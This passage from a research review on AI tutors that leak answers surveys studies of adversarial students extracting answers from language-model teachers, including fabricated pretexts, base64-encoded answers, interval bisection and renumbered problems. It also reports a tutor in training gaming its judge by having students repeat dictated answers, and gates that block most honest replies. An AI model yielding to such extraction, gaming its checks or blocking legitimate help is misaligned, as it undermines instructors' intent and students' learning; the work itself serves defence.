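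The prompt also fixes the format of the reply. The teacher has to classify the error as one of three types (a mistake about the order of events, about what a frame shows, or about what the question asks) and then fill in four fields: a short text, a list of frame numbers, time markers, and picture regions. The teacher can use a frame number to show the student where to look, but can hardly use it to reveal that the object is a book. The format doesn't limit what the teacher writes in the short text, so the answer could still leak there.

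Finally, the teacher has to apply the prompt's "blind test". A hint is too revealing if someone who had not seen the video could work out the answer from it.

### How far the blind test reaches

One training example shows an acceptable hint. The question asks which object a person put down: the clothes, the book, the shoe or the dish. The student chose the clothes, which were prominent in the picture. The teacher told it to watch the person's hands in frames 13 to 15 and see which object went from being held to lying on a surface. The student then chose the book, which was right.

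Somebody who hadn't seen the video could not infer "the book" from this hint, so it passes the blind test. But the student has seen the video, and the teacher has found the decisive moment for it. Whether that is steering depends on the purpose of the exercise. If the student is meant to learn to recognise objects, it still has to recognise the book itself, but if it is meant to learn to search a video for the relevant action, the teacher has already done most of the searching. The blind test detects only hints that contain the answer, not those that make it easy to find.

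The test also relies on the video as a separate source that the hint can point to. For a text question like the one about the coat, a designer could separate the steer from the honest hint by hiding the question instead and showing people only the hint and the four options. Most people who saw "So did the shop take off more than it added?" would pick the only option with a lower price, while people who saw the advice to choose a starting price and work out the two changes in order could only guess.

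The teacher also runs the prompt's blind test on its own hints. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a version that measured the accuracy of separate models, again with a hint-writer that saw the correct answer. The researchers trained text-only models to pick the correct one of four options, either from the options alone or from the options and the hint. The hint never raised their accuracy significantly, and they did no better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

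### What the constraints achieved

Huang, Qin and colleagues checked 200 interactions by hand and classified the leaks as direct or partial. The percentages are consistent with 200 hints for each version of the prompt.

| Prompt | Direct leaks | Partial leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 15.5% | 24.0% | 39.5% |
| Fixed format only | 6.0% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Prohibitions only | 1.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
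| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prohibitions, which include the paired examples and the blind test, reduced leaks far more than the format did. Direct leaks fell to about a tenth of their former rate, and partial leaks fell to a sixth. The paper doesn't define a partial leak, but the category presumably includes some steering. If so, instructions can also reduce steering, though less reliably than they reduce direct leaks.

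Together, the format and the prohibitions prevented more leaks than their separate results would suggest. The format alone halved the leaks. If it had also halved the leaks that remained under the prohibitions, about 5 of the 200 hints would still have leaked the answer, but none did. The format may make the prohibitions easier to follow, because it leaves little free text in which to break them. The researchers also chose the final prompt after several rounds of testing, so it may have been fitted to the kinds of leak they already knew about.

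A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each hint has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of seeing no leak in 200 hints is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/200 = 1.5 per cent

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A leak rate above the bound would probably have produced at least one leak in the sample. The bound accounts for sampling error but not for leaks the checkers missed.

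Even a leak rate of 1.5 per cent could mean up to about a hundred leaked answers over a whole training run. The student made eight attempts at each of 4,000 questions, or 32,000 in all. The share of attempts that needed a hint fell from 26 per cent early in training to 14 per cent late. At an average of about 20 per cent, the teacher would have written about 6,400 hints.

Some indirect evidence suggests that direct leaks were rare. When students retried roughly 1,000 failed attempts after one hint, about 45 per cent of the retries succeeded. If the hints had usually contained the answer, nearly all the retries should have succeeded. This is weaker evidence about steering, which can raise a student's chances without making success certain.

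### The same teacher without the key

In another run, the teacher received the question and the failed attempt but not the answer key. The program called the teacher only after a failure, so the call itself still indicated that the attempt was wrong. The table compares the trained students on two tests and on the average of all eight tests in the paper. Video-Holmes tests whether the student can work out causes and plots from several parts of a video, and VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning.

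| Training | Video-Holmes | VSI-Bench | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 46.2 | 32.8 | 50.4 |
| Teacher without the key | 44.7 | 38.4 | 53.6 |
| Teacher with the key | 52.3 | 38.9 | 56.5 |

On average, a teacher without the key produced about half the improvement of a teacher with it. On VSI-Bench the key hardly mattered. On Video-Holmes the student scored 7.6 points higher when the teacher had the key, and did slightly worse with a teacher that lacked it than with no teacher. The teacher, GLM-4.5V, answers about half the questions correctly on both tests, so its own ability doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a teacher can often spot a spatial mistake by looking at the frame again, but needs to know how a story ends to tell which clue the student missed.

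These students did better when their teacher had the key, but most students in *SocraticPO* did worse. The stricter prompt may explain the difference, since *SocraticPO* only told its teacher to prefer hints. It could also matter that a video gives the teacher something to point at besides the answer. Neither explanation has direct support yet. Huang, Qin and colleagues also report no leak rate for the run without the key, so some of the 7.6 points could come from steering that the checkers did not count as a leak.

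The training also penalizes the student for needing a hint. A correct first attempt earns 1 point, not counting a separate reward for following the format. After a hint, the program subtracts 0.3 whether or not the next answer is correct, so a correct answer earns 0.7 and a wrong one earns −0.3.

The average score was 56.5 with a penalty of 0.3, compared with 54.4 at 0.1 and between 53.4 and 54.0 at 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The researchers conclude that a small penalty lets the student rely on the teacher and a large one wastes the teacher's help. But scores don't fall steadily as the penalty rises above 0.3, so the exact best value may be partly due to chance. Like the reduced reward in *SocraticPO*, the penalty makes a leaked answer less valuable to the student but doesn't make the teacher leak less.

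### Students who don't ask for the answer

The student in this experiment receives one hint and tries again, so the teacher never has to refuse a request. Other studies with cooperative students have also found fairly low leak rates. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), the teacher was explicitly told not to reveal the final answer. The answer still appeared word for word in up to about 8 per cent of hints from a model with 8 billion parameters, and about 2 per cent from one with 70 billion. These figures include some false alarms, because the program that searched for the answer could match a number that was there for another reason.

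Real students are mostly cooperative too, but not always. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) studied 309 students on a cybersecurity course at a US university. Their teacher was GPT-4o, which was told to act as a Socratic mentor and had no access to solutions. Students asked directly for a solution in only 3.5 per cent of their 142,526 messages, but that is still about 16 requests per student over the semester. The requests were concentrated in certain conversations. About a quarter of the conversations in which students kept pasting in code and error messages contained at least one request, compared with 12 per cent of those in which students asked focused questions of their own. A teacher for a real course therefore has to withstand some requests for solutions, though students seldom keep asking for a whole conversation.

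### Students who want nothing else

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested how well an instruction not to reveal the answer holds up against a student who only wants the answer. They used 240 school mathematics problems, divided equally among four difficulty levels. The teacher always had the answer key, and its prompt told it to guide the student and never reveal the answer, whatever the student tried. The prompt stated the answer four times, three of them within the prohibition.

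The researchers first tried six kinds of fixed message. On average across six teachers, a made-up context that seemed to justify revealing the answer was the most effective, working in 74 per cent of conversations. Appeals to rapport worked in 67 per cent, reframed requests in 66, deliberately wrong answers in 64, plain demands in 50 and emotional pressure in 47. Plain demands rarely worked on two of the teachers, Llama-3.1-8B (11 per cent) and Qwen2.5-32B (6 per cent). A teacher can apply an instruction most easily when the student openly asks for what it forbids.

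The result for wrong answers also matters for honest students, who often give wrong answers. The student in the experiment gave them on purpose, but the teacher's tendency to correct mistakes doesn't depend on the student's motives.

The researchers then had a language model play the student. They only prompted one version to extract the answer. For another, they fine-tuned the same model on conversations that were built from 1,000 other problems and full of attempts to extract the answer. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the teacher revealed the answer.

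| Teacher | Student with a prompt | Fine-tuned student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | – | 80 |
| MathDial-SFT | 40 | 70 |
| SocraticLM | 34 | 70 |
| TutorRL-7B | 17 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | – | 4.6 |

How often a teacher model leaks answers can depend heavily on the student. With the same instruction and the same problems, Qwen2.5-32B leaked the answer in 4 per cent of conversations with one student and 70 per cent with the other. A low leak rate measured with a polite simulated student is therefore weak evidence that the teacher would withhold the answer from a determined one.

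The student with only a prompt was a poor attacker and often worked on the problem instead. In 61 to 75 per cent of its conversations with the first three teachers in the table, it stated the right answer before the teacher did. Zhao, Knežević and Käser take this to mean that it had solved the problem with the teacher's help, and it did happen more often on easier problems. But the student's prompt also contained the answer, with an instruction never to state it, so some of these cases may be further examples of a model revealing what it was told to withhold.

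Neither larger size nor training for tutoring reliably prevented leaks. Among the Qwen models, the largest leaked about as often as the smallest. MathDial-SFT, SocraticLM and TutorRL-7B, which other researchers had trained specifically for tutoring, all leaked in at least 70 per cent of conversations with the fine-tuned student. When SocraticLM leaked, it did so after fewer than three turns on average.

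GPT-5, a leading model from 2025, did far better, leaking the answer on 11 of the 240 problems (4.6 per cent). But this count includes only conversations in which the teacher gave the final answer. In one conversation, GPT-5 told the student that the answer lay in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11, and the researchers did not count this as a leak because the instruction allowed it. If the answer is a whole number, that range leaves at most three possibilities, and a student with a list of options could probably have picked the right one at once.

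The other teachers also gave away a lot before the judge recorded a leak. An instruction that protects only the final answer allows a teacher to do every other step. In one printed conversation about a fisherman's catch, the teacher listed the three amounts and asked the student to add them, so the student only had to add 8, 20 and 32. The judge recorded a leak only after the student asked again for the total and the teacher did the addition.

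### Where the figure of 88 per cent comes from

*Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) cites this study for a leak rate of 88 per cent on multiple-choice questions and programming. The study reports that figure for both, but only for one small teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, facing the fine-tuned student, so it isn't a general rate for language models used as teachers.

The multiple-choice questions came from philosophy, law, economics and health, and the teacher knew the right letter. Even with the weaker student, which only had a prompt, the teacher leaked the answer in 46 per cent of conversations, compared with 14 per cent on the mathematics problems. Perhaps it is easier to slip by naming a letter than by finishing a calculation. Withholding the options and the key would make this kind of leak much harder, but the study did not test this.

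For programming, a leak meant that the teacher had supplied code that passed the official tests. The weaker student succeeded 76 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the fine-tuned one. A sufficiently detailed programming hint can itself be the solution. The teacher often began with guiding questions, moved on to an outline and fragments of code, and finally joined the fragments into a working program.

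### Planning and a second look

Zhao, Knežević and Käser tried two ways of making the instruction work better. In the first, the teacher wrote a private note on how to guide the student before replying. In the second, a simple form of release gate, one agent checked each reply for the answer and another rewrote any reply that failed. The table gives leak rates, in per cent, against the fine-tuned student.

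| Teacher and task | Instruction only | With a reviewing agent | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 34 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 82 | 61 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 70 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 88 | 61 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 88 | – | 41 |

Planning did at least as well as the reviewing agent in every case, and it needs only one model. With planning, the two larger Qwen models went from leaking in most conversations to leaking in fewer than one in ten. They could evidently follow the instruction but often failed to when they replied without planning first. The smallest Qwen model improved much less on mathematics, so the benefit of planning seems to depend on how well a model can reason about its own reply.

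Many current models already reason before they answer, so they may get some of this benefit without a special prompt. But the planning prompt also told the teacher to think about how to guide the student without revealing the answer. The researchers did not measure the quality of the hints, so a teacher could have scored well by being unhelpful.

### What an instruction is worth with and without withholding

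A model told not to reveal the answer can do so even when its prompt omits the key. Muttineni and colleagues instructed two small models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, to guide students with hints and not give away final answers. The prompt did not contain the key. On 60 four-step arithmetic problems, the models revealed the answer in 67 and 75 per cent of attempts when a student asked for it under a pretext. The models could solve the problems themselves, so withholding the key could do little to prevent leaks.

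Cupiał and colleagues come closest to testing the two safeguards together. They varied whether the teacher had the answer, but always instructed it to give the most informative help for the student's next try without giving the final answer. The teachers leaked in at most 5 per cent of replies, with or without the answer. The study had no comparison without the instruction, and the students had no reason to press for the answer. Huang, Qin and colleagues instead varied the instruction and always gave the teacher the answer key.

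| | With an instruction | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher has the key | 0% of hints (Huang, Qin and colleagues); up to 5% of replies (Cupiał and colleagues); 5 to 83% of conversations with a fine-tuned attacker (Zhao, Knežević and Käser) | 39.5% of hints (Huang, Qin and colleagues) |
| Teacher lacks the key | Under 5% of replies (Cupiał and colleagues); 67 and 75% of requests under a pretext (Muttineni and colleagues) | No figure |

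The entries come from different tasks, models and definitions of a leak, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless. None of these studies fills all four cells with the same teachers and questions, and none varies access to the answer options. A proper test would also need both a cooperative and a hostile student, because how much an instruction helps depends heavily on which kind of student is asking.

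Until someone runs that test, the best guide is how each safeguard's effectiveness varies with the teacher's ability. Withholding the key protects few answers from a teacher that can solve nearly all the questions, while the prohibitions in *Find, Fix, Reason* removed about six leaks in seven. So with a capable teacher and a cooperative student, the instruction probably accounts for most of the reduction in leaks, though withholding the options still helps.

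Withholding the key protects more answers when the teacher is weaker, however persuasive the student is. Instructions not to reveal the answer are less dependable with weaker teachers, since several of the small models revealed answers under most attacks. The hardest case is a small model helping with easy homework. Withholding the key protects little because the model can solve the problems itself, and a persistent student can often get it to ignore its instructions.

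## Checking the teacher's replies before the student sees them

A designer can limit what the teacher reads, tell it what not to write, and add a release gate that checks each reply before the student sees it. Because the gate checks the text of the reply, it works the same way whether the teacher found the answer in its prompt, remembered it from training or worked it out.

### Draft, check, release or replace

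The program asks the teacher for a draft and sends it to a checker, which compares it with the answer key and with the rules on how much help this student may get. The draft goes to the student only if it passes. If it fails, the program asks the teacher for another one or sends a prepared reply. In the coat question, "It ends up 4 per cent cheaper" would fail, and the student might receive "What amount does the second 20 per cent apply to?" instead.

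The checker can have the answer key because it returns only a verdict and doesn't write to the student. The teacher writes free text, and anything in its context can end up in that text. Macina and colleagues give the correct answer to their leakage judge but not to the tutor. A checker without the key would have to solve the question itself, and could miss a leak whenever it got the answer wrong.

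But the gate's verdict depends on the answer key, so it can reveal the answer. Suppose the gate stops only drafts that state the right answer. A student who asks about each option in turn will get ordinary replies about the wrong options and a stock reply about the right one, which gives the answer away. The teacher can learn the answer in the same way. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate between a teacher model in training and a simulated student. If the teacher's message reveals the answer, the teacher gets back a line such as "Don't directly show me the answer", which confirms that its answer was right. It is safer to stop any draft that confirms or rejects an answer, right or wrong, but then the teacher can't tell students plainly that they have made a mistake.

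The program also has to remove the teacher's private reasoning. Many models reason before they reply, and a teacher is most likely to work out the answer there. Macina and colleagues strip this text before the student or the judges see the reply. The planning teacher that Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested wrote its plan in a separate field called "reason", which must not reach the student either. Private notes are still worth having, because when Xu and colleagues let an untrained teacher solve the problem first and keep its solution in view, its students' accuracy rose slightly, from 45.3 to 48.6 per cent.

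The safest method is to forward only the part of the reply addressed to the student. A program that instead deletes everything between an opening and a closing marker can fail when the model reaches its length limit in the middle of its reasoning. The closing marker never appears, so the program deletes nothing and the student receives the reasoning. With the safer method, the student receives an empty message. This was the result in 70 per cent of the turns of one small untrained model that Macina and colleagues tested. An empty message can't leak an answer, so the model's leak rate of 17 per cent means little.

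### What a checker can recognise

The form of a reply is the easiest thing to check. In *ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a programming tutor writes its question to the learner and any answer in separate fields, and a program rejects any hint whose answer field isn't empty. All the hints from the three main versions of the tutor passed. Passing is little evidence that a hint doesn't leak, because the tutor can leave the answer field empty and put the answer in its question, so Gai and colleagues assessed leakage separately.

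Xu and colleagues ask a language model only whether a message reveals the final answer. They argue that judges given broader instructions can miss an answer disclosed in a single line, or penalize useful help such as an intermediate calculation. But a judge that checks only for the final answer could approve a reply that nearly gives it away. For example, the teacher could say that the coat's price goes up to 120 and then comes down by 24, leaving the student one subtraction.

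Macina and colleagues use a stricter judge. It rejects a conversation if the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution except the arithmetic. Phrasing a hint as a question makes no difference, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor. The judge must quote the offending turn. These criteria would probably catch the question about whether the shop took off more than it added, but they would still let a teacher confirm an answer that the student had read aloud from the list of options.

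Kadir checks the teacher's replies with both ordinary program code and a language model. In this design, the parts that have to be trustworthy are the code that chooses the kind of help, the record of what an instructor has authorised, the two checks, the replacement texts and the log, but not the teacher itself. Nothing the student writes can change the trusted parts, and every reply has to pass through a single release function.

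The system first chooses one of five levels of help:

| Level | What the teacher may do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Ask for the student's next step |
| A1 | Point to a subgoal, without the decisive calculation |
| A2 | State a concept, without applying it to this problem |
| A3 | Name a procedure and let the student carry it out |
| A4 | Give a worked answer, if somebody with authority has allowed it for this problem |

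The fifth level depends on a stored record, so a student can't unlock it by claiming to be a teacher. In a test, the system rejected all 20 such claims and accepted all 20 genuine authorisations.

The code then standardises the characters in the draft and searches for the answer, numbers derived from it, equations, decisive operations and signs of encoding. In the stricter of two modes, a language model also checks the draft, using the reference solution and the conversation so far. If either check fails, the student gets a prepared reply for the chosen level. A check that breaks down counts as a failure. In Kadir's first attempt at the main experiment, all 38 calls to the language model returned errors, which would have blocked all of those drafts under this rule.

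The design guarantees that no draft skips the checks, but the checks can still miss a leak. The code caught 40 per cent of the leaks in 200 test cases that Kadir wrote, and wrongly flagged 80 per cent of the acceptable replies. After Kadir revised the rules to fit these cases, the code got all of them right. It then caught none of the 100 leaks in 200 new cases that used encoded answers. The language model caught 83 of these leaks and wrongly flagged 4 of the 100 acceptable replies.

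Checking replies with a program works better when the forbidden content has a recognisable form. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* describes a tutor for two university courses in which a program looks for blocks of C++ long enough to be a solution. The program also decodes base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, because the logs included a case where the model was persuaded to encode an answer that way. By design, it doesn't catch code split over several blocks, solutions in plain prose, or solutions in another programming language. A detector broad enough to catch solutions in prose would also flag many explanations.

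The system uses a language-model judge for some of these cases. It is given the draft, the permitted level of help and the course material that the tutor looked up, but never the student's message, so a student can't slip instructions to it. But without that message, the judge can't detect leaks that depend on what the student said. For example, "Yes, exactly" is harmless after a student has described a loop, but gives away the answer after "Is it B?"

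### What the student gets instead

A gate can prevent every leak by replacing every reply, so a leak rate means little without the number of replacements. Kadir ran the same 599 drafts from Gemini 3.5 through different gates. A panel of three models decided by majority whether each final reply leaked the answer, and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 2. The last row shows prepared hints at level A1, used without a teacher model.

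| | Drafts replaced | Replies with a leak | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 181 | 1.92 |
| Code only | 503 | 11 | 1.39 |
| Code and language model | 505 | 14 | 1.38 |
| Strictest gate | 581 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Prepared hints only | – | 0 | 1.37 |

The strictest gate eliminated the leaks by replacing 97 per cent of the drafts. At least 400 of those drafts did not leak, according to the panel's majority. Students would have done slightly better with the prepared hints alone, which would also have saved the school the cost of the teacher model. The language-model check stopped only two more drafts than the code did and made no measurable difference to leakage.

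Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a tutoring prompt but no reference solution or gate, leaked somewhat more often than the gated teacher (in 19 of the 599 cases) but was much more helpful, scoring 1.90. Both the model and the prompt differed, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a programming tutor that gets one retry after a failed check and, if that fails too, declines with some guidance. The tutor leaked on 9.8 per cent of the restricted requests, compared with 13.2 per cent without its checking model and 27.0 per cent without the component that chooses the kind of help before drafting. When the teacher model checked its own drafts, it leaked on 16.4 per cent. The uncertainty ranges for the three checking arrangements overlap, but the results give no reason to let a teacher check itself.

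Kadir's gate did better in a second experiment, with 12 kinds of attack on 40 new problems. It replaced 336 of 800 replies, and conversations with a leak fell from 42 to 8 out of 480. Helpfulness fell by 0.19, compared with more than 0.5 in the first experiment. Three people who rated a sample saw a smaller improvement. A majority of them found leaks in 32 of 117 drafts and 16 of 119 released replies. One of the eight remaining leaks was in a conversation that had no leak until the gate replaced a reply.

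When the C++ tutor's judge rejects a reply, the teacher is told which rule it broke and gets one more try. If the code detector still finds a solution in the new draft, the student gets a prewritten hint instead. The tutor's designer counts needless blocking as a fault and measures it, because students who are refused too often can go back to a chatbot without these checks. In the first trial with scripted students, the judge rejected 43 per cent of the replies to honest requests for help.

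The judge's objections were often correct, but the faults behind them lay elsewhere in the system. The system used the student's record to set a limit on help, on an eight-step scale. Confident students got a low limit to make them work, so those who brought broken code couldn't get a useful hint. An instruction to base every claim about the course on retrieved material also led the teacher to invent sources when the search found nothing. In a later run, the teacher obeyed the ban on code but revealed the bug by telling the student to replace "less than or equal" with "less than".

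After several rounds of repairs, the judge sent back none of the honest replies, and a stronger model found none above the permitted level. Each run had only about two dozen turns, so the true rate of excessive help could still be as high as 12 per cent. The designer had also tuned the system on the same scripted students. In the first run, the stronger model wrongly rejected legitimate references because it hadn't received the sources. Correcting this raised the share of replies it judged to be within the limit from 54 to about 77 per cent, without any change to the tutor.

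### Leaks that build up

Several replies that are harmless on their own can together reveal the answer. If the answer is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, a student can ask whether it is above 500, then whether it is above the middle of the remaining range, and find it in ten questions. Kadir tested an attack of this kind, called interval bisection. It succeeded in 7 of 40 conversations without the gate and 4 with it, even though the language-model check read the whole conversation. Those four were half of the leaks that remained with the gate.

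If the student opens a new session, a gate that reads only the current conversation starts from nothing. Muttineni and colleagues therefore keep a ledger for each learner, which records what the teacher has revealed about each problem across all sessions. One of their problems concerns a bus that travels at 54 km per hour for 3 hours and then at 41 km per hour for 2 hours, with a fare of 7 cents per kilometre. The solution has four steps:

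- 54 × 3 = 162
- 41 × 2 = 82
- 162 + 82 = 244
- 244 × 7 = 1,708

The system stores these steps as a graph that shows which results depend on which others. Let *D* be the results that the teacher has revealed, *M* the types of operation it has demonstrated in worked solutions, and *S* the steps that the student has completed correctly. The steps that the student could now derive form the smallest set *C* such that

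*C* = *D* ∪ {*v* : type(*v*) ∈ *M* and parents(*v*) ⊆ *C*}

where the parents of a step are the earlier results it uses. Before releasing a reply, the gate adds the reply's contents to *D* and *M* and works out the new set *C′*. The reply goes out only if *C′* does not include the final answer and

|*C′* \ *S*| / |*V* \ *S*| ≤ τ

where *V* is the set of all steps and τ is a budget, normally 0.5. In other words, of the steps that the student hasn't yet completed, the teacher may put at most half within reach.

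The teacher may reveal 162 in one session and 82 in another, because that is two steps out of four, but it may not then reveal 244. If the student has worked out 162 and 82 without help, only two steps remain, and the teacher may reveal one of them. If the student asks for a full solution to a bus problem with different numbers, the reply contains none of the results above. But it shows multiplication and addition in the same arrangement, so the student could derive all four steps, and the gate blocks it. Rewording the request doesn't help, because the gate checks only the teacher's reply.

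Muttineni and colleagues compared the ledger with simpler gates on 60 problems, using two small models as teachers. Each cell gives the share of attempts that ended with the student having the answer, first for Qwen2.5-3B and then for Phi-3.5-mini.

| Attack | No gate | Gate on each reply | Gate on each session | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the answer under a pretext | 0.67, 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
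| One step per session | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.06, 0.07 |
| Same problem with new numbers | 0.58, 1.00 | 0.58, 1.00 | 0.58, 1.00 | 0.08, 0.18 |

Even the simplest gate stopped the direct attack that the teachers' instructions had failed to stop. Only the ledger helped against renumbered problems, cutting leakage by 86 and 82 per cent compared with the per-session gate. The ledger made no difference when students asked for one step per session, because the per-session gate already stopped most of those attempts on such short problems. In a simulation with up to eight steps and twelve sessions, the ledger reduced leakage through split requests from 33.8 to 24.6 per cent. The remaining leakage came from simulated students who could do some of the steps themselves, which no gate can prevent.

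The ledger depends on recognising when two problems have the same structure. A language model sorted the steps into types and matched 82 per cent of the renumbered problems to their originals. With Phi-3.5-mini as the teacher, the leak rate was 18 per cent, equal to the share of problems the language model failed to match. When Phi-3.5-mini also did the matching, it matched only 57 per cent, and the leak rate was 43 per cent.

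Scripted honest learners completed 98 per cent of the problems with the ledger in place. They asked only for hints and single steps, so this figure doesn't cover the ledger's most doubtful effect, which is on requests for worked examples. Worked examples are an ordinary way to teach, and other designers allow them. Kadir's gate can permit an example of the same form, the C++ tutor's scale includes a worked example on a different problem, and the tutor in Macina and colleagues' study may demonstrate the key idea on another example if the student is stuck. A student practising percentages could fairly see a worked solution about a jacket before doing the coat question, unless the student is meant to discover that the two changes don't cancel, which the jacket solution would reveal.

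A teacher can adjust the budget, but weaker students complete fewer problems when it is tight. In the simulation, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.25 cut leakage through split requests from 24.6 to 13.6 per cent, but it also cut the share of problems that weaker honest learners completed from 94.0 to 85.9 per cent. The ledger also tracks accounts, not people, so a student with a second account starts over.

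### Moving the check into training

Macina and colleagues use their leakage judge only while they train the tutor. The judge votes three times on each practice conversation. If at least two votes are that the tutor gave away the solution, the tutor receives a fixed penalty of 0.2 and no credit for the student's progress. This rule and a similar one against false statements halved the small tutor's leakage in the comparison described earlier, with almost no change in learning gain.

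The effect of training depended on the starting model. Qwen3-14B leaked the answer in 98 per cent of conversations before training and 32 per cent after, while a 27-billion-parameter model leaked it in 9 per cent both before and after. Training still changed how the larger model taught. On a separate benchmark, the share of its moves that supplied answers fell from 15.5 to 2.2 per cent, and the share that asked the student to justify something rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent.

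A tutor in training can also learn to get around the rules. The final test hid the tutor's messages but kept the student's, so some tutors gave the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put it in the student's messages. The judge that checks for factual errors also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates words for the student to repeat.

Penalties may make the teaching worse. Xu and colleagues' best teacher got no reward for a blocked message, but no penalty either, and it scored 79.2 per cent on a benchmark of teaching quality. With a penalty of 0.25 for each blocked message the score fell to 70.6 per cent, and with a penalty of 0.5 it fell to 66.0 per cent. However, their system also blocked and penalised messages that didn't suit the simulated student's preferred style of teaching, so the drop may have little to do with leakage. Macina and colleagues found the opposite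 for their two rules. A scoring model rated the tutor's replies above a human teacher's in 78 per cent of cases when they trained the tutor with the rules, and in 65 per cent without them.

This kind of training adds no delay when students use the tutor and never replaces a good hint, but it only makes leaks less frequent. A designer who wants to stop the remaining 9 or 32 per cent still needs to check the finished replies before students see them.

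### The wait for a verdict

Checks written in ordinary code take almost no time. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, Maiorano (2026) compared systems that mainly screen students' requests to a programming tutor. A rule-based system took 2.5 milliseconds and blocked none of 111 honest requests, but let 46 per cent of the attacks through. A system based on a language model stopped every attack, but took about 1.5 seconds and blocked 18 of the honest requests.

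Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, timed their ITAS tutor, in which one model merges the drafts of three others. Merging took a median of 0.9 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the number of users and the type of service, and whole replies took about 3 to 9 seconds. A checker that returns a short verdict might be faster than a model that writes a full reply. If a draft fails the check, the student waits longer, because the teacher has to write another and the checker may have to read that too.

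A gate also prevents the student from reading the reply while the teacher is still writing it. The C++ tutor partly avoids this by holding back only blocks of code until they are complete, and by calling its judge only on risky turns. Kadir makes fewer calls to its language model by running the code first, so the model checked only 96 of the 599 drafts in the first experiment. This doesn't shorten the wait for students who get a real reply, because only those 96 drafts could still reach them, and each had to go through the second check.

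## How to test whether the barrier holds

A good learning gain doesn't rule out leakage, so a designer who has withheld the options, written an instruction and perhaps added a release gate still has to check for leaks directly. This means checking the teacher's input, its replies, the effect of a reply on a reader, and the scores that remain once the leaks are removed.

### Changing the options and comparing the inputs

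The swap test checks for noninterference, meaning that the forbidden fields have no effect on the teacher's input. The tester takes a stored question, a recorded student attempt and a recorded dialogue, and runs the program that builds the teacher's input. They then replace the answer options with a different list, run the program again and compare the two inputs character by character. Any difference means that the program leaks information about the options. The tester repeats this for the answer key, leaving the recorded correctness mark unchanged, and for every other forbidden field, such as the worked explanation.

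Absurd replacement options work best because they are easy to search for. If option B of the coat question becomes "purple giraffe", searching the teacher's input for "giraffe" shows whether anything leaked and which field it came from. The new list should also have a different number of options, because if both lists had four, the test would miss a program that tells the teacher how many there are. The test doesn't call a model, so a designer can run it on every question whenever the code changes.

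With a recorded attempt, however, the test can't detect options that reach the teacher through the student's messages. To detect those, the tester has to have the student answer afresh with each list and then talk to the teacher. The teacher's input will then differ between runs, if only because language models vary their wording, so the tester needs another criterion. One is to show a reader the teacher's input and both lists and ask which list the student had. If the reader is right about half the time, nothing detectable about the options reached the teacher. In the commission question, the reader would be able to identify the list as soon as the student quoted option E. Running the test after each round shows when the options reach the teacher, and repeating it with a program that cleans the student's messages shows how much the cleaning helps.

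Swapping the answer key in a live run should change only the mark in EducationQ's first teacher input. If a release gate holds the key, the tester should also compare what the student receives with each key.

A system can pass every version of this test and still leak, because the test doesn't look at what the teacher writes.

### Finding leaks in the replies

To find those leaks, a human or automated grader has to read each reply alongside the conversation and the answer key and mark whether it leaks the answer. The resulting leak rate depends heavily on the rubric.

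The annotators for EduFair-Bench first checked whether the student had already stated the content, and then whether the tutor had revealed a result, value, concept or link in the reasoning that the student was meant to reach. In a test of the barrier, a student's earlier statement should clear the tutor of leaking only if the student worked the content out rather than reading it from the list of options.

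The three researchers who labelled the 180 turns for Zhao and colleagues agreed on leakage with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They had refined the rubric in four workshops, using disagreements over the same 18 conversations, so new raters with new dialogues would probably agree less. The model judge agreed with the researchers almost as well as they agreed with one another, which is surprising because its rubric was stricter. This may be because the judge was more lenient than its rubric, as one printed dialogue suggests. In it, the tutor tells the student that the distinction between liquid and gas blurs at high temperature and pressure, then asks for the name of that state. The rubric counts it as a leak when the tutor supplies any link in the reasoning that the student needed to make, yet neither the judge nor the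 researchers marked this turn as a leak.

Other published checks of this kind are much smaller. *SocraticRepair* (2026), which describes a tutor for debugging programs, reports agreement of 0.83 on premature disclosure, based on 40 turns and one third-year undergraduate.

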